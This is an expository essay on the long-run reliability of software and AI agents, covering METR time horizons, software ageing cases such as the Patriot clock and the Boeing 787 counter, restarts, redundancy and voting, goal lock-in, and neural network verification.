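A developer's record is one possible source of evidence for p. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier products, p can be estimated as (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a claim of 0.9 requires eight fault-free products and a claim of 0.99 requires 98.

Verification results can also support a claim that a program has no faults. Suppose a team expects a program to contain two faults before verification, and the team's verification method has caught 95% of the faults in comparable programs. The team then expects 0.1 faults to remain, so the probability that none remain is at least 90%.

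Both calculations require knowledge that nobody has with certainty, because a product that has never failed may still have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest a weaker claim, that the earlier products were so close to fault-free that the difference hardly matters. This claim can't guarantee that a product will never fail, but a remaining failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour lowers the predicted probability of ten years without failure by less than 0.01 percentage points.

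Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives address. They also proposed counting how many such systems had never failed this way in service. These were plans for experiments, so they don't yet provide a value of p.

A machine-checked proof is probably the best evidence available, but any estimate of p also has to allow for errors in the specification and the assumptions, such as the one that hid the cache fault in seL4. A value of p applies to only one version of a program. If a program rewrites itself every night, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance that every version over ten years is fault-free is 2.6%.

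### METR's time horizons

Nobody can give a credible value of p for an AI agent based on a language model, because there is no complete specification of what the model should do. Forecasts therefore have to rely on how often agents succeed. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit, which relates an agent's success rate to the length of its tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon. METR's newer suite contains 228 software tasks. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, it used a length supplied by an expert. Agents then attempt each task repeatedly without help. For each agent, METR fits a curve on which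 the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

A time horizon of five hours means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take people five hours, however long the agent itself takes. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run before it fails.

A 50% success rate is too low for unattended work. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also gives horizons for 80% success, which were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. METR had too little data to measure horizons for 95% success with confidence.

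### A constant failure rate for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to calculate the missing horizons. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent whose 50% horizon is T₅₀ then completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

so T₅₀ is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps and a mistake in any of them ruined the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

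The horizon for any other success rate q is T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5. For 80% success this is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, for 90% about a seventh, for 99% about a seventieth and for 99.9% about a seven-hundredth. When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Their ratio, 0.25, was close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data.

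The constant-rate model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's time horizons on its original suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The constant-rate model predicts 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times the measured figure.

Other recent models deviate in the same direction. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's type of curve to the results of ten leading models on the newer suite. For nine of them, the 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. On the original suite, the fitted curves for o3 and GPT-5 imply ratios of about 0.27 and 0.29, closer to the predicted 0.32 but still below it.

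Part of the discrepancy may come from using human time as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take humans longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. A small change in an agent's success rate can therefore greatly change its estimated horizon within that range, which includes Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 27 minutes.

### Whether the rate changes during a task

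In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k < 1 and rises if k > 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Taken literally, they mean that an agent that has got through the start of a task becomes less likely to fail.

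For the same 50% horizon, a falling failure rate predicts more success on long tasks and less on short ones than a constant rate does. With k = 0.6, an agent completes a task ten times its 50% horizon 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a constant rate. If its 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, its 99% horizon is about 15 seconds, compared with four minutes under a constant rate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its 99% horizons are about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

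The apparent fall in the failure rate may also be an illusion, as Ord suggested in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It completes 25% of 16-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would then complete about 6% of 32-hour tasks. It actually completes 12.5%, so its failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant on each task.

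Zhao proved that if a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a constant failure rate on every task, and even with rates that rise.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ on a task of length t, it succeeds twice with probability exp(−λt)² = exp(−λ × 2t), which is also its chance of completing one task of twice the length at the same rate. This equality holds for every λ, so it still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks. The task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on both runs should then be exactly half its ordinary 50% horizon. It should be less than half if the failure rate falls during tasks and more than half if the rate rises.

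In METR's data, the two-success horizon of a typical leading model was 70% to 76% of its ordinary horizon. For all five leading models on the original suite, the difference from 50% was unlikely to be due to random error. The evidence from the newer suite is weaker, and no leading model shows a clear difference when the analysis includes only tasks whose human times METR measured.

These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. For example, anything that makes repeated runs succeed or fail together would also lengthen the two-success horizon. AI assistants did much of the paper's mathematics and coding, and Zhao reports having checked that work personally. Even if the analysis is right, it can't show whether agents get worse during a task or whether a task's difficulty for them grows faster than the time it takes a person.

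Experiments that vary the length of a run while keeping the task the same can separate these explanations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews one in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of tasks given in isolation, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks followed a long history of other interactions, even though the information they needed was still available to the model. In another study, software agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated commands that had failed. Both results suggest that an agent's failure rate can rise with the length of a run, at least when the agent keeps the whole history in its context.

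### From one task to continuous operation

An unattended agent usually has to complete many tasks in succession, so its consistency matters. A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that the 50% horizon for succeeding on four attempts out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single attempt. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts that it would be four times shorter. Agents therefore tend to solve a given task nearly always or nearly never, more than the model predicts. This consistency is little help if the agent can't choose its tasks.

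The newest time horizons are too uncertain for precise predictions of long-run reliability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little data for setting an upper limit. Under a constant failure rate, 12 hours implies a 10% chance of completing 40 hours of human work without failure, and the confidence interval implies a range from 0.4% to 66%. Even at 66 hours, the chance of completing a working year of 2,000 hours without failure is about one in a billion. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

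METR's tasks also differ from continuous operation. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to limits that METR acknowledges: computers score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few tasks penalize mistakes. In real use, an agent may delete a file or send a payment that nobody can recover. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that results from real work are already falling behind extrapolations of METR's results, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted.

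The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that no theory can yet predict how agents deteriorate over long runs. It also finds that reliable execution depends increasingly on the software around the model, which manages its work and helps it recover from errors. This software can stop one mistake from ruining later work, for example by restarting a task or taking a vote among several agents, but only if something detects the mistake before the damage becomes permanent. None of the calculations from time horizons account for recovery, since they count a task as either completed or failed.

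## How running software deteriorates and how it is kept reliable

A program's code stays the same while it runs, but the state it keeps in memory changes. Many long-running programs become more likely to fail the longer they run, because they accumulate problems such as memory they never release, files they never unlock or rounding errors that grow over time. Engineers call this software ageing. A constant failure rate λ doesn't fit these programs, since it would mean that an hour of operation leaves a program no more likely to fail than before.

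Suppose the averaging program reserves 100 bytes for each second's readings and never frees that memory. It loses 8.6 megabytes a day, which a day-long test is unlikely to reveal, and about 3 gigabytes a year. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* gives a mathematical model in which the failure rate rises as leaked memory accumulates, but settles at a constant value if there are no leaks.

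Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, tested twelve small web services written by language models for signs of ageing. Three AI tools wrote four services each, one tool in JavaScript, one in Python and one in Rust. All twelve programs passed functional tests and then handled a steady stream of requests for 48 hours. Memory use on the server rose significantly in eleven of the twelve. The steepest rise was 4.4 megabytes an hour. At that rate, the machine's 16 gigabytes would fill in about five months.

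The researchers measured the memory of the whole server, so some of the growth may have been harmless, and two days of data is little support for a five-month forecast. Programs written by people showed similar or stronger trends. But the code contains plausible causes. In one excerpt, an image converter deletes its temporary files only after sending the finished picture, so if the conversion fails, the files stay on the disk.

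### Two clocks

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The computer counted the time since it was switched on in tenths of a second, then converted the count to seconds using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time was slightly too small. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the relative error was very nearly 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, the clock was therefore wrong by

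360,000/2²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud travels a long way in that time. The radar predicted the area where the missile would appear next and ignored everything outside it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) lists how far that area shifted from the target.

| Hours of operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
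| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the area. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

The prediction depends on the difference between two times, so the same clock error in both should cancel. Skeel explained that the errors differed because engineers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

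The Patriot's designers expected it to move often and to operate for only a few hours in one place. Restarting it every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept the error small. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours, but nobody used the data to calculate when the system would become ineffective. The Army warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

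The Boeing 787 had a software fault that had no effect until a generator control unit had been powered continuously for 248 days. A counter in the unit then overflowed, and the unit switched to a failsafe mode. The regulator did not state the counter's size, but 2³¹ hundredths of a second is 248.6 days, which suggests a signed 32-bit counter. According to the directive in the Federal Register (2015), if the four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all shut down at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, even in flight.

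Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to cut the power at least every 120 days, which cost $85 in labour each time. Two intervals total less than 248 days, so an airline that missed one power-down would be safe if it did the next on time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the power-downs with corrected software.

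### When a planned restart helps

Restarting a program before it fails is a standard way to counter ageing. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) named the practice, modelled it mathematically, and described its use in an AT&T system that collected billing data. They recommended restarting a server when it is least busy. After a restart, a long calculation can resume from a saved intermediate result, called a checkpoint.

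In their model, a program starts clean, later becomes degraded, and can fail only once it is degraded. An operator can restart a degraded program before it fails. Either a restart or a repair after failure makes the program clean again. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, extended the model to any distribution of failure times. Let m be the average time the program stays clean, a the average time to repair a failure and c the average time for a planned restart. F(t) is the chance that a degraded program fails within t hours. If the operator restarts the program t₀ hours after it becomes degraded, and an hour of downtime costs the same whatever its cause, the long-run fraction of time lost is

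[a F(t₀) + c(1 − F(t₀))] / [m + a F(t₀) + c(1 − F(t₀)) + ∫₀^t₀ (1 − F(t)) dt].

The numerator is the expected downtime in one cycle, which runs from one clean start to the next, and the denominator is the expected length of the cycle.

The best t₀ depends on whether the degraded program's failure rate rises with time. If it rises enough, there is an ideal moment for the restart. If it is constant or falling, waiting for a while is never best, and the operator should restart the program either immediately or never. With a constant rate λ in the degraded state, an immediate restart loses less time if

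c/a < m/(m + 1/λ).

For example, a program might run for ten days on average before it starts to deteriorate, then fail about five days later. A failure causes two hours of downtime, and a restart causes five minutes. The program is down for about 48 hours a year without restarts and about three hours with them. Restarts reduce downtime as long as each takes less than 80 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the operator can tell when the program has degraded. If the operator can't, restarting on a regular schedule can still help, because a recently started program probably hasn't degraded yet, so its overall failure rate rises the longer it runs. But if a program doesn't age, as in the original averaging program with its occasional loose cable, regular restarts only add downtime.

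A restart also can't remove damage that the program has saved and will load again, which limits how much restarting can help AI agents. An agent that performs worse after a long history may do better if it restarts with only a short summary of its work in its context. But if it has written a false conclusion into that summary, the new run begins with the same mistake.

### Recovery from any state

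An invariant proof starts from a state in which the invariant holds. If cosmic radiation flips a bit in memory and breaks the invariant, the proof gives no guarantee about what follows. In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described self-stabilising systems, which reach a legitimate state from any starting state in a finite number of steps and then stay in legitimate states until something disturbs them.

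His best-known example has n machines in a ring, and exactly one at a time should have permission to act. Each machine stores a number from 0 to K − 1, where K is at least n, and can read the number stored by the machine before it.

- The first machine has permission when its number equals the last machine's. It acts by adding 1 to its number, returning to 0 after K − 1.
- Any other machine has permission when its number differs from the number before it. It acts by copying that number.

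Some machine always has permission. If no machine after the first has it, all the numbers are equal, so the first machine has permission. The other machines only copy, so they run out of moves unless the first machine keeps acting. The first machine therefore keeps counting, and since the other n − 1 machines can't hold all K values, it eventually reaches a value that none of them has. It can act again only when the last machine has that value, which requires every machine in between to have copied it. All the numbers are then equal, and only the first machine has permission. From then on, permission passes around the ring one machine at a time.

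If three machines hold 0, 2 and 1, the second and third both have permission, which is an error. If the second acts, the numbers become 0, 0 and 1. If the third acts, they become 0, 2 and 2. Either way, only one machine then has permission.

Self-stabilisation suits unattended software because nobody has to notice the damage or identify its cause. However, it guarantees only that correct behaviour will return eventually, and the system may do harm in the meantime. Disturbances must also be rare enough for the system to finish recovering, and the recovery code must remain undamaged, because self-stabilisation does not repair faults in that code.

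It also requires a definition of a legitimate state, which is hard to write for an AI agent's notes and plans. Many agents nevertheless have enough information to notice that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the full records of 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failed runs, no agent acted on it. It is less certain whether a checking program could use this evidence, because the study covered only failed runs and can't show how often similar evidence would cause false alarms in successful ones.

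### Three copies and a vote

Another approach is to run several copies of a component and take the majority answer. Suppose three copies each independently give a wrong answer with probability p. The vote fails if at least two of them are wrong.

1. A particular pair is wrong and the third copy is right with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, so the total is 3p²(1 − p).
2. All three are wrong with probability p³.
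3. Adding these gives 3p² − 3p³ + p³, so

P(vote is wrong) = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million, a 333-fold improvement. If p is above one half, voting makes failure more likely.

Over long periods, voting among three copies helps only if somebody replaces the copies that fail. If each copy fails permanently at a constant rate λ, its chance of surviving t hours is R = exp(−λt), and the chance that at least two of the three survive is 3R² − 2R³. The system is therefore more likely to survive than a single copy only while R is above one half. Without replacements, the system's mean time to failure is 5/(6λ), shorter than the 1/λ of a single copy.

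If the failure rate λ is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a single copy has a chance below one in 6,000 of lasting ten years, and three copies without repair have a chance below one in 13 million. If a technician or a program replaces any failed copy every day, the system has a chance of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ of failing on a given day and a 94% chance of lasting ten years. This assumes that the voting mechanism never fails and that the copies fail independently.

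It is reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns are independent if the copies have separate power supplies and cases, but the assumption is false for design faults. Three copies of the same program all fail on the same input, so the vote fails with probability p, just as a single copy does. The four control units on the Boeing 787 had the same counter, so all four would fail at the same moment if they were switched on together. Starting them on different days would have separated the failures without removing the fault.

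Programmers might avoid this problem by separately writing several versions of a program from the same specification. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986 by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with at most about 170 if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result.

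Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers working separately can make the same mistake on them. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each of three versions fails independently on a tenth of those, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand overall. On a hard input, a majority vote fails with probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028. Over all inputs, the vote fails with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than 90 times the figure if the versions failed independently over all inputs. Voting therefore still reduces the failure rate below that of a single version, but by a factor of less than four.

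Testing can't show that versions fail independently enough for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the versions would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred years of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli object to multiplying the failure rates and presenting the product as the system's reliability, not to writing several versions.

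### A million steps by voting

Voting can work extremely well when the errors are mostly random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system made every move correctly with 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

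Each agent chose only one move. Its instructions contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. The system collected replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, independently, and the wrong replies all agree, the right answer wins with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

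Suppose p is 0.999. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. With a lead of two votes it is about 35%, and with a lead of three, which the researchers used, it is 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task of the same kind would need few extra votes.

Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to plan. The steps were all small and alike. An agent needed only a short description of the position, not a long history. Each step had one right answer, so the system could compare replies exactly. Because the researchers already knew the solution, they could measure the error rate on sample steps and choose k before the main run. Ordinary office work has few of these features. The researchers leave open which important tasks people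 or programs can divide this finely.

The errors also had to differ between replies. In two separate runs on 10,000 sample steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both, but one step in the full task needed 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted replies were wrong more often and tended to be wrong on the same steps, so the system discarded them. If the model had preferred a wrong answer on even one step, voting would probably have chosen it. When p is 0.4 and the winner needs a lead of three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers its chances.

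*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting among agents, assumes that errors are independent across calls to a model with different random seeds. Changing the seed can change which words the model chooses, but it doesn't change the trained parameters, so the calls share any mistakes the model learned. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for many agents reaching the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. It represents this with a hidden event that has probability π and pushes many agents towards the same error. If the majority is wrong whenever the event occurs, adding agents cannot reduce the failure rate below π. If π is one in 10,000 per step, a million-step task would have about a hundred such errors.

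Having agents debate one another doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a message in a debate can be persuasive but wrong. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) therefore excludes general debates from its theory, in which agents check one another's claims. It describes the million-step result as a similar arrangement.

### Preserving the same bits for a very long time

In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI could keep an institution's goals stable for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. A computer can store a detailed statement of a goal, or an entire AI system, as bits and correct any that change.

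The voting calculation supports the storage part of the claim. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and a program compares eleven copies every year and restores the majority value. A bit is lost only if at least six copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 462 × 10⁻³⁶. A trillion-bit file then has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing even one bit in a billion years.

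As with the 27 program versions, the small number holds only if failures are independent. A war, a deliberate attack or a fault in the program that compares the copies could damage them all together. Someone or something must also keep replacing the hardware for as long as the storage is meant to last. These are serious problems of protection and maintenance, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right that random decay need not limit how long information lasts.

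Error correction preserves a program's bugs along with the rest of its code. Each control unit on the 787 could hold a perfect copy of its software, and every copy would still overflow on day 248. If a stray particle had happened to fix the faulty code, error correction would have restored the fault. Similarly, a system that protects a badly stated goal from change also preserves the mistake, and stronger protection makes the mistake harder for anyone to correct.

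A program's behaviour can change even if its bits don't, because it also depends on its inputs, and a learned component may respond to unfamiliar inputs in ways that nobody intended. If an AI system continues to learn, its parameters change too, and error correction can't distinguish useful learning from a change of goal, because the system wrote both deliberately. Its owners could keep a copy of the original and periodically compare the working system with it. This would show whether the two now disagree, but the original might be wrong about a situation its makers never imagined, and every fresh copy would be wrong in the same way.

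The argument for lock-in therefore makes a strong case that a goal's description could last, but a weaker case that the system would keep pursuing what its makers meant. To do that, the system must have had the intended goal from the start and must apply it correctly in new conditions, and storing the description can't ensure either.

### Software that has to change

Most useful software can't go ten years without changes. Starting in the 1970s, Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, formulated laws of software evolution. They apply to what he called E-type programs, which are part of a real-world activity such as banking or air traffic control. According to his law of continuing change, people must keep adapting such a program or it becomes steadily less satisfactory. According to his law of increasing complexity, these changes make the program more complex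 unless somebody works to prevent it.

Lehman contrasted E-type programs with S-type programs, for which a fixed specification is the whole requirement. A program that sorts a list is S-type, and once proved correct it can stay as it is. Installing a different sensor can change what the averaging program must do, so that program is not S-type, even though it looks like it is.

Lehman's laws are generalisations from a limited number of systems and, unlike the three-copy formula, were not derived mathematically. Some of their predictions have failed. Lehman expected growing complexity to slow a system's growth, but in 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that the Linux kernel had been growing at an increasing rate for years. The law of continuing change has held up better, partly because it is close to common experience.

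An update can reset the count of failure-free hours. But if engineers can repair a proof to fit the new code, the guarantee is as strong for the new version as it was for the old one, and they don't have to wait for those hours to build up again.

Klein and colleagues recorded what this cost during the original work on seL4.

| Change | Size of the change | Effort to prove the kernel again |
|---|---|---|
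| A system call that combines a few existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered about 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the earlier proof effort |
| Single-use permissions for replying to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

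The last change was small but took a lot of work to verify because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under tightly controlled conditions. After the change, it did so while sending messages, and the team had to show that every invariant about permissions still held there. Some did not, so the team changed them and proved the new ones for the whole kernel. Small optimisations that did not change the kernel's visible behaviour took little work to prove again.

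An update can therefore take much longer to verify than to write. A developer who must fix a security hole today may have to choose between running the old version, with its known fault, and a new version whose proof is unfinished.

### Repairing proofs and maintaining code automatically

Tools can automate part of this work. In 2021 Talia Ringer and colleagues described Pumpkin Pi, which repairs proofs in Coq after a programmer changes how a program represents its data. Suppose a program stores whole numbers in a simple form that suits proofs, and the programmer switches to binary to make it faster. Every proof about the old form then breaks, although the numbers are the same. Pumpkin Pi translates the old proofs using a proof that the two forms correspond exactly, then suggests a new proof script that a person can read and maintain.

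Coq checks the new proof like any other, so users don't have to trust the repair tool. Someone still has to read the new theorem, because Coq would also accept a valid proof of a weaker statement.

The method works only if the old and new versions are related in a way the tool can use. seL4's reply permissions were harder to handle because they made some old invariants false. Repairing that proof meant finding new invariants, which requires understanding the kernel.

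Most software has no proof to repair, and its maintainers rely on tests to find out whether a change has broken something. Benchmarks published in 2026 measure how well AI agents maintain software over many revisions. *SWE-CI* contains 100 tasks from real code repositories, each covering on average 233 days of development and 71 successive changes. An agent has to develop the code over many rounds, so a poor early decision can make later rounds harder. Most of the models tested avoided breaking something that had worked in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

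Those models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better. A broken test is also less serious than a failure in service, because a developer who sees it can undo the change. But tests reveal only the damage that somebody thought to test for, so agents can harm a program without failing any. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents repeatedly extended their own code as the requirements changed, and the code usually became more repetitive and tangled, much as Lehman's second law would predict for a program that nobody works to simplify.

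## Proving properties of neural networks

The code of a neural network is short and seldom needs repair. In each layer, it multiplies numbers, adds the results and applies a simple function to each sum. The network's behavior depends almost entirely on its parameters, the thousands or billions of numbers set by training. The designers' reasons for each line of seL4's code guided its proof, but nobody can give such reasons for the parameters of a trained network.

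A verification tool therefore treats the network as a fixed calculation f and tries to prove a statement of this form:

for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) lies in the safe set S.

The input region is the precondition, and the set of safe outputs is the postcondition. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, five inputs that describe the situation in the air, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. A common requirement is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

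These networks contain no loops, so the proof needs no invariant. The question is also decidable, unlike the corresponding question about programs in general, but it is hard to answer because there are so many cases to check.

### A network with two units

Most units in such networks compute ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

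Suppose the network's input x can be any number from 0 to 1, and its output y must never exceed 0.6. Testing a million values of x would reveal no violation, but would leave the values in between unchecked. The proof method that needs the least computation passes whole intervals through the network.

1. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. 0.5 − x also lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5.
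3. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 1.

This is true, but it doesn't prove that y stays below 0.6. The calculation allows both units to output 0.5 at once, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

Splitting the region at 0.5 solves the problem. When x is at most 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5. When x is at least 0.5, the second outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5. The two halves cover every input, so the maximum of y is 0.5.

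It is also possible to avoid the split by bounding each unit with a straight line. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the two units, this gives

ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x and ReLU(0.5 − x) ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x.

Adding the right-hand sides cancels x and leaves y ≤ 0.5. The general method, called linear bound propagation, works better than intervals because it keeps information about how each quantity depends on the input.

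Zonotopes, another common representation, do something similar with shared error terms. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two inputs that each range from 0 to 2:

x₁ = 1 − ½ε₁ − ½ε₃ and x₂ = 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂,

where each ε can be anything from −1 to 1. Intervals alone put x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 4. In the zonotope ε₁ cancels, so the sum lies between 1 and 3.

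In larger networks even these bounds are too loose, and they get looser with each layer. The best tools therefore combine them with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound. The tool first computes bounds for the whole region. If they don't show whether the requirement holds, the tool picks a unit whose input could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases, each with tighter bounds. It drops a case once the bounds prove the requirement there, and stops if it finds an input that breaks it.

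The procedure must end, because once a case fixes the sign of every unit, the network is linear there and the tool can solve the case exactly. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a proof is practical only if the tool can discard nearly all of them in large groups.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The goal of 3-SAT is to find true or false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or d". Every known method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

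1. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For the clause above, it has the unit ReLU(b − a − d). With inputs of 0 and 1, this unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, it has two units for each variable, combined as ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1). This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
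4. One output of the network adds up the clause units and the other adds up the terms from step 3.

Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly decide whether any network has a violating input could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. A violating input is also easy to check once found, which puts the problem of deciding whether one exists in the class NP and makes it NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that NP differs from co-NP, the class that contains the complementary problem of deciding whether a network has no violating input. If they are right, some true safety properties have no short proof.

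The theorem concerns the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark made from 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them. People mostly learn by trying whether a tool can verify a particular trained network.

### What the tools can verify

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,618 questions about 553 networks, the smallest with about 100 parameters and the largest with 138 million. Tools had between 20 seconds and ten minutes to answer most questions. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and an incorrect answer lost 150.

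The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A measure of distance from the target keeps falling | 68 | 12 | 0 |
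| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases keep their label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image don't alter its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
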